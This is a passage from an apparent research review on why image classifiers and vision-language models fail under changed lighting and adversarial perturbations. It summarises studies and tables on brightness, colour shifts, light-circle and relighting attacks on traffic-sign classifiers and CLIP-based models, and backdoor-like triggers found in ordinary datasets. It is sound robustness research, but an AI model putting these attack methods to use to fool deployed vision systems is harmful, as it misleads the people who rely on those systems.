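The bound applies to mean brightness, but an attack can also target a quantity computed by adding some pixel values and subtracting others, such as the strength of a very fine stripe pattern. Mean brightness varies by tens of levels between photographs, so a change of 2 levels hardly matters. The strength of a faint stripe pattern may naturally vary by less than 2 levels, so the same change can be larger than any difference in the training images.

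Changes in brightness can disrupt an attack that uses noise. In *On Brightness Agnostic Adversarial Examples Against Face Recognition Systems*, Singh, Momiyama and colleagues (2021) attacked four face recognition networks with noise capped at 4/255, then randomly varied the brightness of the attacked images. An ordinary attack passed one person off as another in 21 to 34 per cent of these trials, while an attack designed for varying brightness succeeded in 34 to 52 per cent. The effect of a noise pattern therefore depends partly on the brightness for which the attacker computed it.

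### Brighter and darker photographs

Most experiments on brightness date from 2017 to 2024, and many used CNNs that newer designs have replaced. The results are best treated as a record of older models, though they still help explain how a change in lighting flips a prediction.

ImageNet-C, a standard test of how well classifiers handle damaged images, includes brightness as one of its 15 kinds of damage. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied each kind to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. For each kind, they added up a network's error rates over the five levels and divided by AlexNet's total to get a percentage score, where lower is better.

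ResNet-50 scored 57 on brightness, its best result, 66 on fog, 71 on contrast, 80 on Gaussian noise and 89 on frosted-glass blur, its worst. These scores don't rank the kinds of damage by severity, because they are relative to AlexNet's errors, which differ from one kind to the next. On undamaged photographs, ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9 per cent and AlexNet 43.5 per cent, a ratio of 55 per cent. The brightness score is almost the same, so ResNet-50 kept nearly all of its advantage over AlexNet when the brightness changed, but it lost most of that advantage under glass blur.

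In *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Hu, Shi and colleagues measured accuracy when only brightness changed. They multiplied the pixel values of 50,000 ImageNet photographs by 24 factors between 0.5 and 2.9, capping the results at 255. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at some of these factors.

| Network | × 0.5 | × 0.9 | Original | × 1.5 | × 2 | × 2.9 |
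|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 79.99 | 85.49 | 85.75 | 80.57 | 71.64 | 53.92 |
| DenseNet | 78.99 | 82.06 | 82.15 | 77.32 | 69.31 | 53.21 |
| VGG19 | 76.14 | 82.00 | 82.52 | 76.19 | 65.62 | 45.39 |
| MobileNet | 73.85 | 80.35 | 80.70 | 74.53 | 64.44 | 46.31 |
| GoogleNet | 72.24 | 76.01 | 75.85 | 72.78 | 66.45 | 53.00 |
| AlexNet | 58.34 | 70.86 | 71.61 | 63.49 | 48.60 | 28.52 |

Dimming photographs by a tenth, roughly the change that flipped the label in the worked example, lowers ResNet50's accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point. Ordinary ImageNet networks are therefore much less sensitive to brightness than the classifier in the example, and only a large change in brightness reduces their accuracy substantially.

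ResNet50 loses 5.8 points when the light halves and 14.1 when it doubles, although both change the light by a factor of two. Halving keeps most of the detail, but doubling clips every pixel value above 127 to 255, which erases the differences between those values. Much of the loss at high factors may come from this clipping, although the training photographs may also have included fewer overexposed scenes than dark ones.

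These accuracies understate how many answers change. A wrong answer can become right, offsetting a flip in the other direction, and one wrong label can replace another without affecting the score. An attacker who chose the worst of the 24 factors for each photograph would also lower accuracy at least as much as the worst single factor does. ResNet50's starting accuracy of 85.75 per cent may also be too high. It is well above the 76.1 per cent that Hendrycks and Dietterich's error rate implies, perhaps because some of the 50,000 photographs came from the training set.

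### Negatives and shifted colours

Some early experiments changed images in ways that real lighting cannot. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, replaced every pixel value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 − x. This swaps black and white but keeps every outline in place. They trained networks on ordinary images and compared their accuracy on ordinary and negative test images. For traffic signs, they also tested ten people, who had a reference picture of each sign.

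| Classifier and images | Ordinary (%) | Negative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 99.21 | 34.65 |
| Nine-layer CNN, CIFAR-10 | 84.01 | 47.88 |
| Eight-layer CNN, colour traffic signs | 98.54 | 12.66 |
| Ten people, colour traffic signs | 98.48 | 97.31 |

People's accuracy fell by about one percentage point, which is direct evidence that the signs remained recognisable. The network did only somewhat better than random guessing, which would have scored 3.76 per cent.

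Hosseini and colleagues attribute the differences to variety in the training images. Birds in CIFAR-10 come in many colours, so a network has to learn features that pale and dark birds share, while every copy of a given traffic sign has the same colours. Adding training images without this variety did not help. When the team added shifted and mirrored digits to the training set, accuracy on negative digits fell further, to 12.38 per cent.

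Negatives test a classifier's response to contrast more than to overall brightness. An image with a mean of B has a negative with a mean of 255 − B, so a photograph of medium brightness keeps almost the same mean, but every edge reverses direction. The filter (−1, 0, 1) gives 70 on the pixels 50, 80 and 120 but −70 on their negatives 205, 175 and 135, and ReLU replaces −70 with zero. Standardising each image would not undo the reversal, because it cancels scaling only by positive numbers, and a negative scales pixel values by −1.

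In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) later changed the colours of CIFAR-10 images instead. They converted each image to hue (the position on the colour wheel), saturation (the strength of the colour) and value (the largest of the red, green and blue numbers). They then shifted the hue and saturation of all pixels by random amounts and kept the value fixed. They tried up to 1,000 shifts per image, stopping when the network made a mistake.

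The accuracy of VGG16, a standard CNN, fell from 93.6 to 5.7 per cent. The first random change of hue was enough to fool the network on just over 14 per cent of the images. Most of the drop came from searching for a change that worked, which shows how much more harmful a worst case can be than an ordinary distribution shift. The accuracy of a network adversarially trained against small-norm attacks also fell, from 87.3 to 8.4 per cent, so its resistance to small changes in each pixel did not carry over to a large, smooth change of colour. A VGG16 trained on colour-shifted images was still 69.1 per cent accurate.

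We can learn little about brightness from this attack, because it keeps each pixel's value (the largest of its three colour channels) fixed. This doesn't fully control brightness, since the average of the three channels can still change. For example, pixels of (200, 100, 100) and (200, 0, 0) both have a value of 200, but their averages are 133 and 67.

### Light that falls unevenly

The brightness masks of Jain and colleagues make it possible to separate the amount of light from its pattern. At one setting, a smooth mask darkens an image gradually towards one corner. A striped mask alternately darkens and brightens bands, and a third mask darkens the centre. The formulas for the masks give the average change in brightness before any clipping. The other rows of the table show how much of its original accuracy each network lost.

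| | Smooth | Striped | Dark centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change (levels) | −70 | −18 | −112 |
| VGG16 on CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 65.6% | 72.3% |
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | 7.2% | 54.7% | 66.7% |
| VGG16 on TinyImageNet | 31.1% | 88.6% | 87.3% |
| ResNet18 on CalTech256 | 25.8% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The smooth mask removes about four times as much light as the striped one but does far less harm. If these networks relied mainly on overall brightness, the smooth mask should have done more. The stripes create jumps of about 140 levels between neighbouring bands, and edge filters respond to these jumps as they would to an object's outline.

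The third mask shows how the assumption that altered images stay recognisable can fail. It lowers pixel values by about 200 levels at the centre, where photographers usually place the object, and so turns nearly everything there black. A network may misclassify such an image simply because too little of the object is still visible. Jain and colleagues consider most of their altered images recognisable but do not report testing this with people.

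A reflection is another local change in light. In *Adversarial Examples with Specular Highlights*, Vats and Jerripothula added an artificial bright spot to 10,000 ImageNet photographs, in 25 positions and four sizes, and tested eight CNNs. Accuracy fell by about 20 per cent with the artificial spots, and by about 35 per cent when they photographed glossy prints with a real reflection. The 35 per cent figure is probably inflated, because they printed only photographs that ResNet-101 had already misclassified with an artificial spot.

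Part of the effect must come from spots that cover the object. But the classifiers also failed on some images where the spot was in the background and hid nothing important. Heatmaps of the regions behind each prediction showed that the spots made the classifiers rely on other parts of the picture. Further training on images with highlights did not improve the classifiers enough to solve the problem.

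### Real lamps and real cameras

Multiplying pixel values in a file only approximates changing the light. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) used a real camera instead in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. In a dark room, they displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a large screen and photographed the screen with two ceiling lamps on or off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images. Its test set covers 1,000 of the originals, each photographed with automatic exposure and with 27 combinations of sensor sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture.

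The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, on the original files, with automatic exposure, averaged over all manual settings, and at the best manual setting. SwinV2-B, OpenCLIP-h and DINOv2-g are transformers, and the last two were trained on very large image collections.

| Network | Original | Automatic | All manual | Best manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
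| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

Accuracy at the best camera setting is close to accuracy on the original files, so most of the loss comes from the settings rather than from photographing a screen. The slowest shutter speed admits 250 times as much light as the fastest, the widest aperture admits about 10 times as much as the narrowest, and the highest sensitivity amplifies the signal 64 times as much as the lowest. Together, these make the brightest setting about 160,000 times as bright as the darkest, so some of the photographs are almost entirely white or black. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that some have lost essential visual features.

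With automatic exposure, switching the ceiling lamps on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points in the four networks for which the team reports the comparison. With manual settings, the largest differences ranged from 11.7 to 18.2 points. A fixed camera setting that suits one kind of light can therefore work poorly in another.

Some photographs taken at the camera settings where ResNet-50 did best were so pale that people would struggle to make out the object, while some taken at the settings where it did worst were easier for people to interpret. Lost detail can't fully explain the network's errors on photographs that people find clear. Baek and colleagues argue that cameras should capture what the network learned from its training images, even where that differs from what looks good to people.

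They also found that simulated damage is an unreliable substitute for real damage. When they trained a ResNet-50 with two strong digital augmentation methods, which distort the training images in varied ways, its accuracy rose from 51.0 to 57.4 per cent on ImageNet-C but fell from 49.6 to 49.1 per cent on ImageNet-ES. Replacing half of the training images with real photographs from the studio, without the digital methods, raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES to 55.8 per cent.

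A screen produces its own light, so a ceiling lamp affects it differently from a dog or a wall. To avoid this problem, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced ImageNet-ES Diverse, with 192,000 photographs of objects that don't emit light. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes them as photographs of printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. Prints reflect light as real objects do, but they are flat, so the objects in them still don't cast shadows on themselves.

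In *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*, Hsiao, Huang and colleagues attacked traffic sign classifiers with a simple circle of light on the signs, like one that sunlight or a headlamp might produce. They used a simulator to predict how the light would change the picture, and a search that adjusted the circle using only the classifier's confidence scores. The table shows how often the attack succeeded within 120 queries to the classifier on GTSRB, a German dataset, and LISA, an American one.

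| Dataset and classifier | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, first network | 65.1% | 94.2% |
| GTSRB, second network | 60.9% | 93.4% |
| LISA, first network | 82.2% | 87.3% |
| LISA, second network | 73.0% | 98.8% |

The team then tried the attack on four real signs, using reflected sunlight by day and a flashlight by night. The classifier misread all four in both conditions. Four signs are too few to estimate a success rate, but the results show that the effect also occurs outside the simulator.

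Hsiao and colleagues suggest that the GTSRB networks are weaker at night because their training images include few night scenes, whereas LISA includes many. That would be an ordinary distribution shift, without a shortcut. The results only partly support this explanation. The first LISA network is nearly as vulnerable by day as by night, but the second is 26 points more vulnerable at night, despite its night-time training images.

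Training on attacked images cut the attacks' daytime success rates to between 12 and 21 per cent. Three general defences, including JPEG compression, changed the rates by no more than 6 points. Training on attacked images worked better here than training on highlights did for Vats and Jerripothula. The attacks, datasets and training methods all differ, so the reason for the difference in results is unclear.

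### Vision-language models

Newer systems combine images with text. The circle of light that fooled the traffic sign classifiers hardly affects CLIP, but a more flexible attack does. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, introduced the Illumination Transformation Attack, which relights the whole scene. It describes the light as a sum of several sources. At a point z in the picture, the total is

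F(z) = Σ Iᵢ × exp(−‖z − pᵢ‖²/(2rᵢ²))

where pᵢ is the position of source i, Iᵢ its intensity and rᵢ the radius over which it spreads. An image generator called IC-Light redraws the photograph under this light. A search program proposes 20 arrangements of three sources, keeps what works best, and repeats this for up to 200 rounds. It aims to make the model less confident in the correct label. A penalty discourages images that differ too much from the original, and another keeps the sources apart.

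Liu and colleagues tested four versions of CLIP on 300 photographs, with 80 possible labels. For comparison, they ran Hsiao's attack, an earlier attack that uses shadows, and their own relighting with randomly placed light sources. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Original | Circle of light | Shadow | Random relighting | Optimised relighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
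| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97 | 94 | 84 | 71 | 46 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98 | 97 | 82 | 81 | 64 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98 | 97 | 95 | 93 | 84 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93 | 93 | 79 | 67 | 51 |

They then tested the relit images on larger models that caption pictures and answer questions about them. The search had targeted only image encoders of the kind these models use, not the models themselves. They used GPT-4, a language model, to judge how well the captions matched the pictures and whether the answers were correct. All figures are percentages.

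| Model | Captions: original | Random | Optimised | Questions: original | Random | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.6 | 69.0 | 63.7 | 68 | 59 | 48 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.1 | 69.2 | 61.6 | 64 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenFlamingo | 70.2 | 66.4 | 53.9 | 45 | 40 | 19 |
| BLIP-2 with ViT-L | 75.1 | 67.4 | 60.9 | 63 | 48 | 38 |
| BLIP-2 with ViT-G | 75.0 | 69.5 | 62.0 | 54 | 51 | 33 |
| InstructBLIP | 76.5 | 69.0 | 63.2 | 68 | 57 | 44 |

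Random relighting alone accounts for 26 of the 51 points that OpenCLIP lost, and for a large share of the losses in several other models. The models may be sensitive to unusual light even when nobody optimises it. But IC-Light redraws the photograph, so it may also alter textures or small details, and those changes may have caused some of the loss. The experiment has no condition in which IC-Light redraws a picture without changing its light.

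The evidence that the images still look natural is weak. GPT-4o, an AI model, rated their naturalness on a four-point scale, and no people rated them. The originals averaged 3.65. For OpenCLIP, randomly relit images averaged 2.56 and optimised ones 2.11. The drop of more than one and a half points for the optimised images is considerable on such a short scale. The objects may still be recognisable, but the test didn't measure that.

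Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models resist the attack somewhat better. Their largest CLIP model lost the least accuracy, but the four models also differ in their training data. In question answering, the two LLaVA models, the largest of the six tested, lost 20 and 21 points, about the same as BLIP-2 with ViT-G.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The 2026 attack by Zhao and colleagues also targeted versions of CLIP. Neither study's results necessarily apply to the multimodal models released in 2026.

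### Three explanations for the same flip

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog" in ordinary light and "cat" in dim light. This could happen if dogs were brighter than cats in the training data and the classifier learned to use brightness as a cue. Dimming the picture would then move the score towards "cat", even though the evidence from shape stays the same.

Lost detail would explain a flipped prediction equally well. The classifier may give brightness no weight and rely on whiskers, fur and the outline of the ears, which disappear in the dark. The steep losses in overexposed photographs, the blackened centres in Jain's images and the extreme camera settings in ImageNet-ES all fit this explanation at least as well as a shortcut.

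The photograph may also have been close to the decision boundary for other reasons, so that any small change in the scores could flip the label. An optimised attack makes such a flip more likely because it searches for an effect of the light that pushes the score across the boundary. The network that Lengyel and colleagues trained under a single light showed that such failures don't require a link between light and label.

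Apart from the experiment by Tachet des Combes and colleagues, none of these tests measured whether brightness predicted the label in the training data. Most also report only how many answers were wrong, not which wrong labels were given. Those labels would help show whether the classifier relied on brightness. If it had learned to associate darkness with cats, dimming the images should make it mistake dogs for cats much more often than cats for dogs.

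## Whether spurious correlations explain adversarial examples in general

Some researchers attribute adversarial examples in general, not only those involving brightness, to spurious correlations. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) describes this as the prevailing argument in the few papers that consider both problems, and disputes it. People who make this argument often treat two separate questions as one: whether an image property is part of what makes the label correct, and whether a small-norm attack can reverse that property.

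### Four kinds of feature

Both core and spurious features can be robust or non-robust. A feature is robust if it still predicts the label after the worst change a small-norm attack can make.

| | Robust | Non-robust |
|---|---|---|
| Core | The outline of a dog | The fine texture of its fur |
| Spurious | A large gap in brightness between dog and cat photographs | A faint compression trace found mostly in one class |

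Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) defined these terms precisely in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. In their definition, a feature is a function φ that assigns a number to each image x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × φ(x) is positive, so that φ(x) tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive even when an attacker makes the allowed change to each image that lowers y × φ(x) the most.

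Mean brightness and the fine stripe pattern described earlier are both averages of pixel values, with all plus signs for brightness and alternating signs for the stripes. Suppose that, on either feature, dogs average g levels above the midpoint between the classes and cats average g levels below it. If an attack can change each pixel value by ε levels and no pixel clips, it reduces the feature's usefulness from g to g − ε.

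If dog photographs have an average brightness of 150 and cat photographs 90, g is half the difference, or 30, and an attack with a cap of 8 reduces the usefulness of brightness to 22. If the stripes have an average strength of 1 level in dogs and −1 in cats, the same attack changes their usefulness from 1 to −7, so they indicate the wrong class. Brightness would also be non-robust if its two averages were 123 and 117, because the attack would reduce its usefulness from 3 to −5.

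Fur texture is real evidence that an image shows a dog, but an attacker can overwrite it with changes too faint for people to notice. Relying on this texture makes a network vulnerable, even if it has learned nothing spurious. The table leaves out model-specific flaws because they don't reflect any property of the data.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The best evidence that attacks exploit patterns in the data comes from an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that look mislabelled. They started with an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include dogs and frogs. For each training image, they picked a target class and altered the image until the network classified it as the target. Their attack, projected gradient descent, changes the image in small steps that raise the target's score, and after each step it trims the total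 change to fit the cap. They then added the altered image to a new training set with the target as its label, so a picture of a dog that the network now classified as a frog was labelled a frog.

They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. If the attacks had only hit random weak points of the original network, the altered pictures would contain no information about real frogs, and the new network would score about 10 per cent by guessing. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment with randomly chosen targets in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), and their network scored 62.0 per cent.

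In a harder version, the target is always the next class in the list, so every dog is labelled "frog" and every truck "aeroplane". The shape of a dog now predicts the label "frog" perfectly, and a network that relied only on shape would misclassify every ordinary photograph. In the replication, the network still classified 33.4 per cent correctly, so it must have learned something from the faint alterations, even though shape alone was enough to fit the training labels.

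Ilyas and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are real regularities rather than accidents of a finite training set. Their results support this well, but they don't show that the features are spurious, because core features would also help a network classify new photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to build a training set without non-robust features. To make each example, they adjusted one training image until it produced activations similar to a second image's in a network's last hidden layer, then gave it the second image's label. They used an adversarially trained network, so the adjusted images should contain mainly the robust features that such a network uses. For comparison, they made another set with an ordinary network. The table gives the accuracy of Crawford and colleagues' replications, in per cent.

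| Training images | Training method | No attack | Cap of 3/255 | Cap of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 94.1 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Original | Adversarial | 87.8 | 83.2 | 61.6 |
| Rebuilt with an ordinary network | Ordinary | 81.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Rebuilt with an adversarially trained network | Ordinary | 84.5 | 42.2 | 2.0 |

Changing the training images raised accuracy against the weaker attack from 3.7 to 42.2 per cent, even though training involved no attacks, so the dataset clearly affects vulnerability. The benefit almost disappeared against the stronger attack. Earlier work took this as a sign that robust features alone can't make a network robust, but Crawford and colleagues argue that the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features. When they used the network trained on those images to rebuild the dataset a second time, the new images looked like the starting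 images rather than the classes they were labelled as, much as they do with an ordinary network.

### Triggers in ordinary datasets

If the weakness comes from the data, one should be able to design an attack from the data alone. Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026), in *Statistical Adversaries*, searched ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels and used statistical controls to discard links that could be due to chance. The remaining patterns shifted networks' predictions in predictable ways, were more targeted than general image damage, and worked across different architectures.

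Most attacks that transfer between networks begin with a search on at least one network, so their success could reflect something the networks share besides their training data. Mandal and colleagues derived their patterns from the statistics of the images, without tuning them on any network, which makes a cause in the data more likely. The strength of the effect is less clear. According to a short summary on DocShare, a site that hosts a copy of the paper, the target label rises into the top few guesses but does not consistently rank first. If that is accurate, the patterns are much weaker than an ordinary small-norm attack, which makes almost every prediction wrong.

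Research on backdoors suggests the same. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, usually planted in the training data, that makes a model give an answer the attacker has chosen. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes a trigger that nobody planted: a small change to a picture can make a classifier answer "tennis ball" because of the nature of that class in ImageNet. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) used 100 images to construct triggers that worked on three CNNs. The triggers also worked on other architectures trained on the same dataset, and the paper concludes that the dataset is an important root cause of the vulnerability.

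Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, also warn that attackers may be able to exploit shortcuts that models learn from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. Shah and colleagues showed the same mechanism in artificial data, where their universal perturbations altered almost nothing but the simplest cue.

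Transfer between architectures is weaker evidence than it seems, however. According to *Frame the adversary* (2026), researchers often attribute the transfer of attacks that alter an image's frequencies (its coarse and fine wave patterns) to biases that neural architectures have in common. Networks trained on ImageNet share both a dataset and many design choices, so a trigger that works on all of them could come from either. Training one architecture on several datasets would separate the two explanations, because a trigger that comes from the data should stop working on a network whose training images did not link the trigger's pattern to the label.

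A pattern can also be strongly linked to a label without being spurious. Tennis balls are round and yellow-green, so a faint round, yellow-green patch could be a weak version of a core feature.

### Failures without a link between light and label

In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) removed the link between lighting and label. They rendered about half a million images of 3D models from 11 categories, with the same plain material on every object and a constant background. They lit each scene with one to four lamps and chose the lamps' positions, sizes and colours at random, in the same way for every category. They also standardised each image, which cancels a uniform offset or gain.

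They then took new images that a network classified correctly and searched for small lighting changes that made the network misclassify them. The search tries a group of slightly different lamp settings, selects the most promising, and bases the next group on them, for up to 15 rounds. It stays within the range of lighting used in training. The table shows how often the search succeeded and how much the settings changed, as a percentage of their range. ViT and DeiT are transformers.

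| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Correct images flipped | Average change in lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 42% | 6.52% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 36% | 5.36% |
| Truly Shift Invariant Network | 80% | 25% | 6.72% |
| ViT | 58% | 65% | 4.63% |
| DeiT | 63% | 51% | 4.54% |

Moving the camera was even more effective, turning 71 per cent of ResNet18's correct answers into wrong ones with an average change in position of 1.83 per cent.

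These figures are averages over ten runs of 20 images each. If all 200 images were independent, the margin of error on the 42 per cent would be about 7 percentage points. The networks were also not very accurate. A network that is wrong a quarter of the time would have a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of failing at least once in ten independent lighting conditions. It is therefore unsurprising that a search finds errors, and their closeness to correctly classified images is more informative.

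As with Lengyel and colleagues' network, changes in lighting flipped predictions even though lighting had never predicted the label. The experiment doesn't rule out other features of the data as the cause. For example, a category that fills more of the frame reflects more light towards the camera, and different shapes cast different shadows. A network could learn such patterns from these images, and new lighting could disturb them. The result is therefore compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' view, but it counts against the claim that every failure under new light comes from a spurious link between light and label.

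Madan and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, arguing that in data with many dimensions, most examples lie close to a true boundary between classes, so a slightly misplaced learned boundary leaves errors near most of them. They tested this on lists of numbers that were all between −10 and 10 in one class and all between 20 and 40 in the other. Any single number is therefore enough to identify the class, and the data contains no spurious features. Networks with over 99 per cent accuracy still had errors near almost every correctly classified example until the training set became very large. Going from 20 to 100 numbers per example increased the training data needed for robustness almost a hundredfold. With 500 numbers per example, even 10 million training examples were not enough.

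They also took one robust network, trained on 100,000 examples of 20 numbers each, and repeated its training, changing one part at a time. With newly drawn training data, the search found nearby errors for 8 per cent of correctly classified examples. The figure was 22 per cent with new random choices during gradient descent and 99 per cent with different initial weights. The same data can therefore produce either a robust or a vulnerable network.

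Resolution also affects adversarial vulnerability in real images. On VegSeed, one of the image datasets in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), the mean squared change needed to cause an error fell about fifteenfold as the resolution rose from 64 to 400. The paper does not establish whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or the networks themselves.

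### Model-specific flaws

An attack doesn't have to use the data's features even when they are available. Preetum Nakkiran demonstrated this in 2019, in a reply to Ilyas and colleagues. As Crawford and colleagues describe it, his attack pushes one network towards the target class while keeping a group of identically trained networks that differ only in their random starting points at the original class. If the target class is "frog", adding a frog's features to the picture would change the other networks' answers too, so the attack has to use something peculiar to one network.

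Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with mislabelled images, this time using Nakkiran's attack to alter them. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs.

| Target class | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.0% | 11.3% |
| Next in the list | 33.4% | 7.8% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent, so the new networks learned almost nothing about the classes from the images made by Nakkiran's attack. The attack also usually failed when the team applied the same slight flips, crops, rotations and colour changes that they had used in training. Its images kept the target label only 3.9 per cent of the time, and 85.7 per cent went back to their original class. Images from an ordinary attack kept the target label 95.1 per cent of the time.

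To find out how common such flaws are in ordinary attacks, the team trained four more copies of each attacked network from different starting points and averaged their predictions. For each successful attack, they calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between the group's average prediction for the original image and its average prediction for the attacked one. This distance is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Finally, they divided it by the average distance between ordinary images of the two classes involved:

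score = distance(original, attacked) / average distance between the two classes

Suppose the group gives a photograph a 90 per cent probability of "dog" and 10 per cent of "cat". If the attacked version gets 88 and 12 per cent, the distance is about 0.02. If it gets 10 and 90 per cent, the distance is about 0.61. If ordinary dog and cat photographs are also 0.61 apart, the scores are about 0.04 and 1. A score near zero indicates a model-specific flaw, and a score near 1 means the attack changed features that all the copies use.

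The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.05. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

| Cap on the attack | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4 | 9.2 | – |
| 3/255 | 32.3 | 8.0 | – |
| 5/255 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 29.8 |
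| 8/255 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 26.1 |
| 16/255 | – | – | 18.1 |
| 32/255 | – | – | 2.3 |

In the ordinary network, about half of the successful attacks at 1/255 exploited flaws. The share was 23.1 per cent with a threshold of 0.01 and 64.3 per cent with a threshold of 0.10. At 8/255, almost none of the successful attacks exploited flaws at any of the three thresholds.

Nearly all successful attacks at the customary cap of 8/255 change features in the data, which supporters of the data explanation can cite as evidence. But the percentages describe what one kind of attack finds, not all the weaknesses that exist. Crawford and colleagues explain that attacks that follow gradients tend to favour data features because those features shape the network during training. In the team's test of Nakkiran's attack, where ordinary attacks were capped at 16/255, 98.1 per cent of the images received the target label.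 Large attacks can therefore still exploit flaws if the attacker looks for them.

The measure also relies on the assumption that whatever affects all the copies comes from the data. The copies share an architecture and a training method, so they could share flaws that don't reflect any pattern in the images. Daniely and Mehalel's proof that untrained networks are vulnerable makes this a serious possibility. Crawford and colleagues say that flaws and data features probably lie on a spectrum, and that their assumption may fail when training runs differ greatly in performance.

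The results for sharpness-aware minimisation are good evidence that the two weaknesses are distinct. This method removed most of the flaws at 1/255 but did not make the data features harder to manipulate. Changing those features took an average of about 3 levels per pixel value after either ordinary training or sharpness-aware minimisation, and about 13 after adversarial training.

### Adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features

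Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training often increases a classifier's reliance on spurious correlations. If these correlations were the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, training that reduces the vulnerability should also reduce reliance on them.

They first studied a linear model that predicts a number Y by multiplying each feature in a list x by a weight in a list θ and adding the products. Only the core features determine Y, but the spurious ones correlate with them. An attacker may change the features by any δ whose norm is at most ε. The largest squared error the attacker can cause is

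(|Y − θ·x| + ε × ‖θ‖)²

where ‖θ‖ measures the size of the weights. Adversarial training therefore penalises large weights, and the type of attack determines how to measure them. For an L2 attack, ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For an L-infinity attack, it is the sum of their absolute values.

Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature are always equal in the training data. A model makes the same predictions on that data whether it puts a weight of 1 on the core feature or ½ on each. If the spurious feature is instead always three times as large as the core feature, a weight of ⅓ on the spurious feature alone also gives the same predictions.

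| Weights (core, spurious) | Penalty, L2 attack | Penalty, L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (½, ½) | 0.71 | 1 |
| (0, ⅓), with a spurious feature three times as large | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When a model spreads its weight over more features, an L2 attacker has to spread a limited budget over more features too. An L-infinity attacker can change every feature by ε, so spreading the weight doesn't help the model. A larger spurious feature still helps, because ε is a smaller fraction of it. In simulations with two core and three spurious features, models relied more on the spurious ones as L2 attacks got stronger. With L-infinity attacks, this happened only when the researchers scaled the spurious features up. When they then broke the correlations, models that used all the features did worse than models limited to core features.

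A large gap in brightness is a spurious feature of this kind. In the earlier example, an attack with a cap of 8 reduced the usefulness of brightness from 30 to 22, but it would reverse any core feature whose g is below 8. So the theory suggests that training against small-norm attacks could strengthen a brightness shortcut. This conclusion is extrapolated from a linear model, and the team's tests on photographs were mostly about backgrounds.

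Those tests used twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks, made by training ResNet18 and ResNet50 against L2 and L-infinity attacks at five strengths each. ImageNet-9 places objects on new backgrounds from either the same class or a random one. Random backgrounds caused a larger drop in accuracy for nine of the ten L2 networks than for ordinary networks, but for only five of the ten L-infinity networks. The drop was 18.9 per cent for the ResNet50 trained against the strongest L2 attacks and 9.7 per cent for an ordinary ResNet50. On Waterbirds, unusual backgrounds hurt all ten L2 networks and six of the ten L-infinity networks more than they hurt ordinary networks.

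Two other datasets, RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M, mark the parts of each picture that belong to the object or are otherwise core. The team added noise to different regions and found that L2 training made networks relatively less sensitive to the core regions in both datasets, while L-infinity training did so only in RIVAL10.

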